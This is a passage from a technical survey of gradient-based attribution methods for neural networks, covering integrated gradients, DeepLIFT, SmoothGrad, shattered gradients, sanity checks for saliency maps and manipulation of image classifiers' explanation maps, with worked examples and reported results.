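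A path method can satisfy all four axioms and still give a feature a negative attribution when raising that feature never lowers the output. For F = ab, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), this happens on a path that goes once around the unit square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Integrating along it gives −1 to a and 2 to b, which add up to the correct total. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such cases with an additional axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative attribution if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual ones. The remaining methods are averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction.

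The second step fails because symmetry constrains the path only when the two features have equal values. As Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas pointed out in 2021, a method can follow the straight line when the values are equal and another path when they aren't. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close this gap by requiring attributions to stay the same when someone changes a feature's units, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and converts the baseline too. Among methods that use a single path without doubling back, only integrated gradients satisfies both this requirement and symmetry.

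The corrected theorems are sound, but one can still reject their axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of a product in which one feature is raised to the power of 100 and another to the power of 1. Integrated gradients assigns the first feature 100/101 of the total, while the Shapley value, a rival method from game theory, assigns each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best for every purpose.

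### A path that runs along a kink

The attribution for the function min(a, b) depends on the method chosen. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), a is smaller than b along the whole path, so the gradient is always (1, 0) and integrated gradients attributes the whole output to a. The Shapley value switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all the orders. Whichever feature comes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". They object to the Shapley value on practical grounds. An image with 10,000 pixels has 10,000 factorial orders, and the intermediate images, part baseline and part photograph, may look unlike anything in the training data.

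Now let the input be (1, 1). The path runs along the line a = b, where min has a kink, so its partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the analogous example for max to show that integrated gradients can be undefined. Software still returns an answer, which depends on how the programmer wrote min. The table is for software that takes the slopes of ReLU and the absolute value to be 0 at 0.

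| Program for min(a, b) | Attribution to a | Attribution to b |
|---|---|---|
| a − ReLU(a − b) | 1 | 0 |
| b − ReLU(b − a) | 0 | 1 |
| (a + b − \|a − b\|)/2 | ½ | ½ |

The attributions sum to 1 in every row because backpropagation returns an element of a conservative gradient, which always gives the correct rate of change along a path. All three programs would therefore pass the recommended check on the total. Only the third satisfies the symmetry axiom, and their disagreement violates implementation invariance.

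The uniform patches that cause ties in max pooling can produce a path that stays on a kink. With a black baseline, dimming the photograph keeps such a patch uniform, so a tie inside it lasts along the entire path.

Small changes to the input can also change the attributions greatly. Integrated gradients assigns the entire attribution to a at (1, 1.001) and to b at (1.001, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that for networks with ReLU or max, there may be no bound on how fast the attributions change as the input changes.

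The kinks can be smoothed by replacing each ReLU with softplus, s(t) = ln(1 + exp(kt))/k, which gets closer to ReLU as k grows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that if every max is first rewritten in terms of ReLUs, the integrated gradients of the smoothed network converge to those of the original as k increases. The theorem covers networks with finitely many units, built from ReLUs and analytic layers, a class of very smooth functions that includes linear layers and softmax. It also requires almost all of the path's length to lie in a region where the original network is smooth and the gradients of the approximations converge to its own. A path that crosses kinks at isolated points can satisfy this condition, but the path along a = b does not, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

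Smoothing still gives a definite answer on that path, but because the path stays on a kink, the answer depends on the program used to compute the function. In a − ReLU(a − b), softplus has slope ½ at 0 for every k, so each feature gets ½, as symmetry requires. But a − ReLU(ReLU(a − b)) also equals min(a, b), and replacing both of its ReLUs with softplus gives ⅔ to a and ⅓ to b, again for every k.

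### Flat stretches that dominate the attribution

The usual case for integrated gradients is that it captures the part of the path where the score rises. Miglani and colleagues tested this on 2,500 photographs and three image classifiers. For each photograph, they found the point on the path where the logit had completed 90% of its total rise, then computed attributions separately for the stretches before and after it. By completeness, the later stretch accounts for only 10% of the summed attribution. They then compared the lengths of the two attribution vectors.

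| Network | Average position of the 90% point | Later stretch ÷ earlier stretch, split at 90% | Same ratio, split at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 1.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 1.05 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.76 |

The later stretch contributed more to the attribution map than the earlier one, even though the logit hardly changed there. In Inception-v3, this was true even of the stretch after the logit had completed 99% of its rise. Completeness allows this because it constrains only the sum of the attributions, and large positive and negative attributions can cancel. The two stretches also gave quite different maps. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, averaged only 0.26 in Inception-v3.

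Their remedy, Split IG, keeps only the earlier stretch of the path. They evaluated it by removing pixels in order of attribution, once from the highest and once from the lowest, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area means a better ranking. For Inception-v3 the area was 0.284 with the earlier stretch, 0.249 with the full path and 0.157 with the later stretch. Attributions from the earlier stretch were also the least affected by small random changes to the photograph. Miglani and colleagues note that attributing the probability can shrink the later gradients through the factor p(1 − p), but only when the probability approaches 1.

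In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) replace the cut-off with a continuous weight. They multiply the gradient at each point of the path by the rate at which the logit is changing there, so flat stretches contribute little or nothing. They also place more of the sample points where the logit changes fastest, which lets 50 steps match the quality of 600 evenly spaced ones. They tested the method on 5,000 photographs. With ResNet-101, when they inserted pixels into a blurred image in order of attribution, their method scored 0.592, compared with 0.498 for integrated gradients and 0.535 for Split IG. When they deleted pixels instead, where lower is better, it scored 0.108, compared with 0.181 for integrated gradients and 0.148 for Split IG.

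In exchange for these gains, the method gives up completeness. Walker and colleagues state that it satisfies completeness under the same assumptions as integrated gradients, but by their own formula, the attributions sum to the integral of the squared rate of change, not to F(x) − F(x′). For f, this sum is 2, although the output rose by only 1. They also report 2 for ordinary integrated gradients, overlooking that the slope is 1 over only half the path. The method is not linear either, because doubling a model's output quadruples its attributions.

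A flat stretch can also be informative. In the linear model s = a − b at a = b = 1, with a baseline of zero, the two features cancel, so the score is 0 along the entire path. Integrated gradients gives 1 to a and −1 to b, which is right for a linear model. Weighting by the score's rate of change gives 0 to both. The pixel tests suggest that the later gradients in image classifiers are mostly noise, so the reweighted method may well rank pixels better there. It seems unsuitable where features oppose each other or where someone needs the attributions to sum to the change in score. Miglani and colleagues more cautiously advise plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path, and comparing the full attribution with the truncated one.

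### The choice of baseline

Another difficulty with integrated gradients is that its attributions depend on the baseline. With input 2, f gets an attribution of 1 from a baseline of 0, but an attribution of 0 from a baseline of 1, where the output is already 1. Both attributions satisfy completeness, because each equals the change in output between its own baseline and the input, and the axioms give no reason to prefer either one.

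For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and conveys no signal, such as a black image. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly to score zero for "elephant", and attributions measured from that photograph would partly reflect the microscope.

A black baseline also gives every black pixel in the photograph zero attribution, because the formula multiplies the average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for those pixels. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that if a network recognised a blackbird by its black feathers, the feathers would get no attribution. They list several remedies that others have proposed, including averaging the results for a black and a white baseline, using blurred or noisy images as baselines, and averaging over photographs from the training set. Averaging over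 many baselines preserves a form of completeness, in which the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the average output at the baselines, but it makes the comparison harder to describe.

In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) suggest that users choose a baseline by asking themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they used either the expected frequencies of the four bases or an average over shuffled copies of the sequence. This treats the baseline as part of the question rather than a technical setting. The attributions still depend on the baseline, but that isn't a defect for an auditor who can name a relevant comparison.

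### Finite steps instead of gradients

DeepLIFT, the method Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in that paper, also compares an input with a baseline, which they call the reference. It replaces the slope at each nonlinear step with the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input, rather than averaging gradients along a path. In f, moving x from 0 to 2 takes the ReLU's argument from 1 to −1 and its value from 1 to 0, so this finite slope is ½, whereas the ReLU's gradient at x = 2 is 0. Multiplying the finite slope by the slopes of the other steps gives x a multiplier of ½, and multiplying that by the change of 2 in x gives an attribution of 1.

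DeepLIFT needs one evaluation at the reference, one at the input and a single backward pass, so it takes much less computation than integrated gradients. It also works in cases where removing one feature at a time shows no effect. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) equals 1 at (1, 1) and stays at 1 if either feature is set to 0. The gradient at (1, 1) is also zero, but DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give each feature ½.

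For min(1, 3), DeepLIFT's basic rule assigns all the attribution to the smaller input, as integrated gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because the output depends on both inputs. They therefore added a rule that treats positive and negative changes separately and gives attributions closer to Shapley values.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's share of the output among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed. Sundararajan and colleagues object that both this method and DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Their example is the pair

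- ReLU(ReLU(a) − 1 − ReLU(b))
- ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(b))

These two networks agree at every input, and both output 1 at (3, 1). The reference is (0, 0). In the first network, the argument of the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and its value from 0 to 1, a finite slope of ½, so DeepLIFT gives 1.5 to a and −0.5 to b. In the second network, 1 is subtracted inside the inner ReLU. Its argument goes from −1 to 2 and its value from 0 to 2, a finite slope of ⅔, and the outer ReLU has slope 1, so DeepLIFT gives 2 to a and −1 to b. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 to a and −0.5 to b for both networks.

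Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the chain rule failing for finite differences. However, the rule holds exactly for a chain of steps with one input each, because the intermediate differences cancel. The problem arises when a step combines several inputs. A finite change then has to be divided among them, and the division depends on where the ReLUs and constants are in the network.

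Layer-wise relevance propagation seems to have the same problem only when it assigns nothing to biases. If it divides everything among the features, it gives the same two answers as DeepLIFT. If it also assigns a share to the bias, the constant −1, then in both networks a gets 3, b gets −1 and the constant gets −1. This agrees with Shrikumar and colleagues' statement that the original rules amount to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor. The attributions then don't depend on the implementation, but at a saturated input they have the same weakness as gradient times input.

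## ReLU networks whose gradients jump between neighbouring inputs

The score of a ReLU network changes continuously as its input changes, but its gradient stays constant for a stretch and then jumps. Two photographs that look the same can therefore get nearly the same score but very different saliency maps. Several methods produce smoother maps, either by averaging gradients or by changing how backpropagation treats ReLUs. But a smoother map may describe a different function from the one the network computes, and some of the cleanest maps hardly depend on what the network has learned.

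### Linear pieces

At any input, each ReLU is either on, with a positive argument, or off. Within a region of inputs where no ReLU switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so its score has the form w · x + c and its gradient is the same vector w throughout the region. At the region's border, the argument of some ReLU passes through zero and w changes. This is true of logits, with or without max pooling, but not of probabilities, because softmax is curved.

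The score s = 2ReLU(a) − 3ReLU(a − b) has a border where a = b.

| a | b | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.97 | (−1, 3) |

Lowering b by 0.02 moves the score by only 0.03 but reverses the sign of the gradient for a and takes the gradient for b from 0 to 3. The gradient jumps by (−3, 3), which is the weight on the ReLU that switched, −3, times the gradient of that ReLU's argument, (1, −1). The size of the jump doesn't depend on how far the input moved. The slope along the border stays the same, so raising a and b together raises the score at a rate of 2 on both sides.

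A deep ReLU network can have far more linear pieces than a shallow one with the same number of ReLUs. With one input and one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs, a network has at most 21 pieces. The function T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) uses two ReLUs, and it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy of T produces two such peaks, a third copy produces four, and so on. Ten copies use 20 ReLUs in total and produce 1,024 pieces between x = 0 and x = 1, with slopes that alternate between 1,024 and −1,024.

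### How fast gradients lose their resemblance

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how this increase in the number of jumps affects gradients. They started with networks that had one input and one output, so that they were simple to plot. Each hidden layer had 200 ReLUs, and the weights were at their random initial values. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

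With one hidden layer, the derivative is a sum over the ReLUs that are on. Moving to the next input switches only a few of them, so neighbouring derivatives share most of their terms, and the sequence of derivatives looks like a random walk. With 24 layers, the sequence looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before. With 50 layers and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the sequence was somewhere between a random walk and white noise.

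Balduzzi and colleagues prove that in a plain network, the correlation between the gradients at two inputs is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers between the neuron in question and the output. They assume that each input activates half the ReLUs in a layer and that a quarter are active for both. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every ReLU on it is active. A fraction 1/2^L of the paths is therefore active for each input, and 1/4^L for both. Because different paths have uncorrelated weights, the correlation between the gradients is the ratio of the second fraction to the first, 1/2^L. For L = 10, it is about 0.001.

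| Network | Correlation | At 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2^L | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Skip connections only | (3/4)^L | about 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Skip connections, batch normalisation and rescaling by β | roughly 1/(β√L) | 0.7 for β = 0.1; 0.1 for β = 1 |

Batch normalisation adjusts each neuron's values to have mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch of examples, and β scales what each layer adds to its skip connection. Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar pattern on small colour photographs, using convolutional networks with up to 50 layers. The gradients became more like white noise as depth increased, and this happened much faster without skip connections.

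The theorem covers networks with random initial weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. It also applies to pairs of inputs whose patterns of active ReLUs overlap no more than chance would produce, whereas two nearly identical photographs share most of their pattern. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the exponential decay occurs between neighbouring inputs in a trained classifier.

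Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give some direct evidence from a trained classifier in *SmoothGrad*. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The classifier labelled every image along the way correctly, but the partial derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole image. This single illustration does not establish how common such fluctuations are.

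### An exact gradient that misses the trend

Suppose a score equals x plus a triangle wave with amplitude 0.01 and period 0.01. The wave rises from −0.01 to 0.01 over a distance of 0.005, a slope of 4, then falls equally steeply. The score never differs from x by more than 0.01, yet its slope alternates between 5 and −3. A ReLU network can compute this score exactly on any bounded range of x.

Backpropagation returns 5 or −3, depending on the piece, and both values are correct. Neither reveals that the score rises by about 1 for every unit of x. On half of all inputs, the gradient even has the wrong sign for any change much larger than one period. Whether it is useful depends on how far the user intends to move x:

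| Change in x, from the start of a rising piece | Predicted from the gradient, 5 | Predicted from the trend, 1 | Actual change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the input n times and averages the resulting gradients:

M(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇s(x + εₖ),

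where each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. As n grows, the average approaches the expected gradient E[∇s(x + ε)]. A ReLU network's slopes are bounded and its kinks have no volume, so one can exchange the expectation and the derivative:

E[∇s(x + ε)] = ∇E[s(x + ε)].

The right-hand side is the gradient of a blurred function, whose value at x is the model's average score over noisy copies of x. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the exact gradient of this blurred function rather than that of the original model.

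The noise level σ determines the scale at which the method describes the model. In the triangle-wave example, noise with σ = 0.01 averages out the wave almost completely, and the expected gradient is 1. With σ = 0.001, about 99% of noisy copies of an input in the middle of a rising piece stay on that piece, and the expected gradient there is 4.9.

The estimate is also imprecise. With σ = 0.01, each sampled gradient is 5 or −3 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 4. The standard error of an average over 50 samples is 4/√50, or about 0.57, so a single run could easily return 0.5 or 1.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 1,600 samples. For a single feature, a finite difference between x − 0.1 and x + 0.1 gives the trend to within 0.1 from only two evaluations.

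Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, and they considered quantitative evaluation of such maps an unsolved problem. On an image classifier, noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and the maps hardly changed beyond 50 samples. Each sample needs its own gradient, so a 50-sample map takes 50 times as much computation as a plain saliency map. Across 200 photographs, they found the maps consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients. They acknowledged that the effect might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

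Noise of 10% to 20% is visible, so the substitute model may score a photograph quite differently from the original model. Checking this takes no extra computation, because the forward pass for each gradient already produces the noisy copy's score. If the average of those scores is far from the clean photograph's score, the map doesn't explain the network's prediction for that photograph.

Blurring also mixes in slopes from beyond nearby kinks. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat at x = 2, but with σ = 1 about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16. The true sensitivity at x = 2 is 0, but the SmoothGrad value does include the slope below 1, which the plain gradient misses because the function is saturated at x = 2.

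### Measuring what smoothing changes

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose measures for both the smoothness of a map and its departure from the model. For smoothness, they treat the map as an image and decompose it into waves across its width and height. A grainy map has much of its power in short waves, which are high frequencies. Their summary measure is the expected frequency,

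EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

where S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω. A lower value means a smoother map.

The departure from the model is the explanation gap, the squared distance between the gradients of the model f and the substitute f̃, summed over inputs:

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx.

The plain gradient uses no substitute, so its gap is zero. For the triangle wave and its blurred version, the squared distance is 16 at every input. Most attribution methods don't explicitly construct their substitute, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap using the difference in expected frequency between a method's map and the plain gradient.

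The same analysis explains why gradients exaggerate fine detail. Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency, so a ripple of height 0.01 can dominate the slope of the score if its frequency is high enough. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which reduces high frequencies the most and leaves mostly the slower variation.

Mehrpanah and colleagues averaged the expected frequency over 1,000 images. These are some of their values, multiplied by 10,000:

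| Method | Small ReLU network | Same design, smoothed activation | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.196 | 0.247 | 0.221 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.205 | 0.253 | 0.221 |

In the small ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by 0.104, and its estimated gap was also 0.104. Training the same design with a smoothed ReLU lowered the expected frequency further and left no gap, because the attribution map is then the plain gradient of the model in use. Across four image sets, two of which were the same photographs at different resolutions, the expected frequency rose as the activation approached an ordinary ReLU.

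When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the networks until performance stopped improving, the smoothest ones were less accurate. To keep the comparison fair in the main experiments, they had stopped training early, at 60% validation accuracy for the larger photographs. Without that cap, the relation between activation and smoothness was less clear.

Their results also do not fit the theory of shattering well. Depth made little difference to the spectrum of the maps, skip connections had a slight effect, and batch normalisation made the maps considerably rougher. These findings need not contradict Balduzzi and colleagues, who compared gradients at different inputs, mostly in untrained networks, rather than neighbouring pixels within one map. A vision transformer gave slightly smoother maps with ReLU (0.239) than with the smooth activation GELU (0.248), the opposite of what Mehrpanah and colleagues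 predicted.

The estimated gap is informative only when it is large. A map and its mirror image have the same expected frequency, so a method could highlight the wrong side of every photograph and still have an estimated gap of zero. The gap itself measures faithfulness against the plain gradient. By that standard, the slope of 1 in the triangle-wave example is unfaithful, even though it exactly predicts the effect of changing x by 0.1 and the plain gradient is wrong by a factor of five.

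### Irrelevant features that pass through ReLUs

Jumping gradients may not be the main reason saliency maps look noisy. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) object that earlier researchers had built methods on that explanation without verifying it. In their account, the maps are noisy because the network fails to filter out irrelevant features. A patch of background turns on some ReLUs by giving them a positive input, and backpropagation then passes gradient through those ReLUs to the background pixels.

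Kim and colleagues covered the top-left corner of every training image in a set of small colour photographs with a patch of random pixels. The patch was useless for classification, and test accuracy barely changed, yet the trained network's gradient was clearly nonzero in that corner. They conclude that saliency maps can be "untruthful".

That conclusion seems too strong, at least for the version of the experiment in which they measured the attributions, where every image had the same patch. A bias can cancel the constant effect of pixels that never vary, so training does not push the network to remove their influence. Changing the patch might then change the score, in which case a nonzero gradient correctly measures the score's sensitivity to the patch. The experiment does support their claim about the forward pass, since the network had not learned to ignore the patch. The two explanations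 are also compatible, because irrelevant features can account for the gradient on the background, and switching ReLUs can account for how that gradient varies between similar images.

One remedy, RectGrad, blocks the gradient at any ReLU where the activation times the incoming gradient falls below a threshold. It generalises guided backpropagation, an older method that passes gradient through a ReLU only if the ReLU is on and the incoming gradient is positive. For the score ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) with both features positive, the gradient is (1, −1), but guided backpropagation returns (1, 0), so feature b disappears from the map even though it lowers the score.

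Kim and colleagues compared methods by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with a constant, retraining the network, and measuring its accuracy. A lower area under the accuracy curve means the method found more informative pixels.

| Ranking | Area under accuracy curve |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.556 |
| Plain gradient | 0.557 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.554 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.550 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.543 |
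| RectGrad | 0.539 |

On this test, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad were hardly better than chance. The differences are small, however. Because a retrained network can learn to use other pixels, the test measures how much the removed pixels reveal about the class, which may differ from how much the original network relied on them.

### Splitting a network into two increasing parts

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, also change the backward pass, but they start from an exact rewriting of the network. It rests on the identity

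ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

Neither max(a, b) nor b ever decreases when a feature increases. Both are convex, meaning that their slopes never decrease along a straight line. At a = 1 and b = 2, ReLU(a − b) is off and its gradient is (0, 0), but the gradient of max(a, b) is (0, 1), which still shows that b is larger. Any ReLU network can be written as f = g − h, where g and h are both increasing and convex, by splitting every weight into a positive and a negative part and carrying two streams of values through the layers.

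Because the streams contain no negative weights, nothing cancels, and both the values and the gradients explode in deep networks. Adding the same amount to both streams keeps the values from exploding in the forward pass without changing f. For the backward pass, Zimmermann and Loho subtract α times what the absolute values of the weights would produce. If w⁺ is the positive part of a weight w, then w⁺ − ½|w| = ½w. Setting α to 0.5 therefore gives the ordinary gradient, up to a scaling factor, and setting it to 0 gives the true gradient of a stream.

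Intermediate values of α gave the best maps. For one layer of VGG16, an image classifier with 16 weight layers, the highest-ranked pixel lay on the object 90% of the time at α = 0.5, 96% at α = 0.35 and 40% at α = 0. So the improvement comes from a quantity that is neither the gradient of the network nor the gradient of g.

The gradient of g has no fixed meaning on its own, because the split is not unique. For example, ReLU(a − b) also equals (max(a, b) + a) − (a + b), and this split adds 1 to the gradient of g with respect to feature a. Srinivas and Fleuret found the same ambiguity in single logits.

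Zimmermann and Loho's main method, SplitCAM, multiplies a layer's activations by these modified gradients and sums over the layer's channels. LayerCAM, an existing method, does the same with ordinary gradients. Zimmermann and Loho chose the layers and settings on 50 photographs and tested on 566 others. For the removal score in the table, they replaced up to 20% of the pixels, highest-ranked first, and measured the area under the drop in the logit. A higher score is better. Each cell gives the method's best result among the settings in their main comparison. Other settings sometimes did better. For example, at a deeper layer of ResNet18, guided backpropagation ranked a pixel on the object highest in 93.8% of photographs.

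| Method | VGG16: top pixel on object | VGG16: removal score | ResNet18: top pixel on object | ResNet18: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM | 93.8% | 2.404 | 97.2% | 1.395 |
| LayerCAM | 85.5% | 2.474 | 97.1% | 1.428 |
| Guided backpropagation | 88.7% | 2.302 | 86.7% | 1.757 |
| Integrated gradients | 79.7% | 1.851 | 77.7% | 1.226 |

SplitCAM's clearest advantage is in locating the object for VGG16. It did not have the best removal score for either network, and that score measures faithfulness more closely than localization does, since a network may rely on the background.

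### Maps from randomised networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on the model. If a map explains what a network has learned, removing what it learned should change the map. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones cumulatively, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own. Separately, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

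The networks included Inception v3 for photographs and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using measures of visual similarity and the rank correlation between pixels, with and without the signs of the attributions.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes |
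| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still highlights most of the digit |

GradCAM uses the gradient of the logit with respect to the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map. Multiplying this map by the guided backpropagation map gives a sharper one, called Guided GradCAM. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM were the two methods that failed, because their maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random.

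The failures matter because guided backpropagation produces some of the sharpest maps. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. An auditor who saw the outline of a bird in such a map could conclude that the classifier had recognised the bird, even though a network with random weights would have produced much the same map. Integrated gradients and gradient times input carry a milder version of this risk. Integrated gradients multiplies by the input's difference from the baseline, and gradient times input multiplies by the input itself, so the object's outline can appear in either map whatever the gradient is.

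Later work disputed how much the test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) accepts that a map should depend on the model but argues that the choice of task can confound the result. Its experiments use images containing several objects, only one of which determines the label. The maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. Guided backpropagation also had the highest removal score of any method that Zimmermann and Loho tested on ResNet18, which suggests that it can rank pixels usefully.

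*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) describes a problem caused directly by shattered gradients. A noisy map changes whenever the weights change, so a test that gives higher scores to maps that change more will favour noisy maps, possibly even when the randomisation hardly affects the model's output.

The triangle wave shows how this can happen. Shifting the wave by half a period changes the score by at most 0.02, so the two models are almost the same. But the plain gradient changes from 5 to −3 or from −3 to 5 at every input away from a kink, while the gradient of the blurred function stays at 1. A test that counted any change in the attribution as a success would pass the plain gradient and fail SmoothGrad.

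## Image classifiers whose explanations change while their outputs do not

An attacker with access to a classifier's weights can alter a photograph almost invisibly so that the network's output stays nearly the same while its attribution map becomes one the attacker chose. This works because the gradient can change direction sharply between inputs that have the same score. Smoothing the network limits how quickly the gradient can change direction, but the map may then describe the smoothed network rather than the one that made the prediction.

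### Maps that an attacker chooses

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that the image classifier SqueezeNet labelled correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. They searched for changes that kept the predicted label but changed the attribution map. In one photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the region the map marked as important to a cloud above the truck. The plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were all vulnerable, though integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate. Even with random noise of the same size, on average fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

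Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. They ran 100 attacks on the image classifier VGG-16 for each of six attribution methods. In each attack they picked two photographs at random, used the map of one as the target, and altered the other by gradient descent to reduce

‖h(x′) − h*‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

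Here x is the original photograph, x′ the altered one, h the attribution map, h* the target map and g the network's output. The first term brings the map closer to the target, and the second, weighted by γ, keeps the output close to its original value. A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear piece, so it gives the search no direction in which to alter the photograph. The researchers replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search, then tested the altered photograph on the original network.

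The six methods were the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns during the backward pass. For all six, the new maps closely resembled their targets, and the changes to the photographs were hardly visible. No predicted label changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. One photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. Three other networks, ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, gave similar results.

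### How the gradient turns while the score stays constant

All the inputs with the same score form a level surface. Moving along this surface leaves the score unchanged, so the slope in every direction along it is zero and the gradient is perpendicular to it. The gradient's direction therefore stays the same where the surface is flat and changes where it bends.

The score s = 2ReLU(a) − 3ReLU(a − b), from the previous section's example of jumping gradients, also gives a small example of this attack.

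| a | b | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| 1.03 | 1.01 | 2 | (−1, 3) |

Raising a by 0.03 leaves the score at exactly 2 but turns the gradient by 108 degrees. With two features, the level surface is a line, and this one has a corner at (1, 1), between the points before and after the change. An attack on a photograph can exploit the same kind of corner, and it can adjust 150,528 inputs instead of two.

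On a smooth surface, the gradient turns gradually. The level lines of the score √(a² + b²) are circles, and moving a distance d along a circle of radius r turns the gradient by d/r radians, which is the circle's curvature, 1/r, times the distance. A move of 0.01 turns the gradient by 5.7 degrees if the radius is 0.1, but by only 0.06 degrees if the radius is 10.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version. Let n be the gradient divided by its own length, so that only its direction counts. For two inputs p and q on the same level surface,

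‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ · d(p, q),

where λ is the surface's largest curvature in the region and d is the length of the shortest path between the inputs within the surface. Two photographs can look nearly identical and still be far apart along a strongly curved surface, so the bound may allow a large change in the map.

At a ReLU's corners the curvature is infinite. For a network with the smooth activation softplus, whose parameter k sets how closely it follows ReLU, they show that λ is at most kC/c. Here c is the smallest length of the gradient in the region, and C is a sum of products of the layers' weight norms (the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights). This implies that lowering k reduces the most the gradient can turn. For a deep network, however, the bound is too loose to be a practical guarantee. With ten layers whose weight norms are all 10, C exceeds 10²⁰, whereas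 two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2.

### Replacing ReLU with softplus

The first two derivatives of softplus, s(t) = ln(1 + exp(kt))/k, are

s′(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−kt)) and s″(t) = k · s′(t) · (1 − s′(t)).

The slope s′ lies between 0 and 1, so the product s′(1 − s′) has a maximum of ¼, reached at t = 0, where s′ = ½. The second derivative is therefore never more than k/4. With k = 10 the limit is 2.5, so a move of 0.01 in t changes the unit's slope by at most 0.025. A ReLU's slope can go from 0 to 1 over the same distance.

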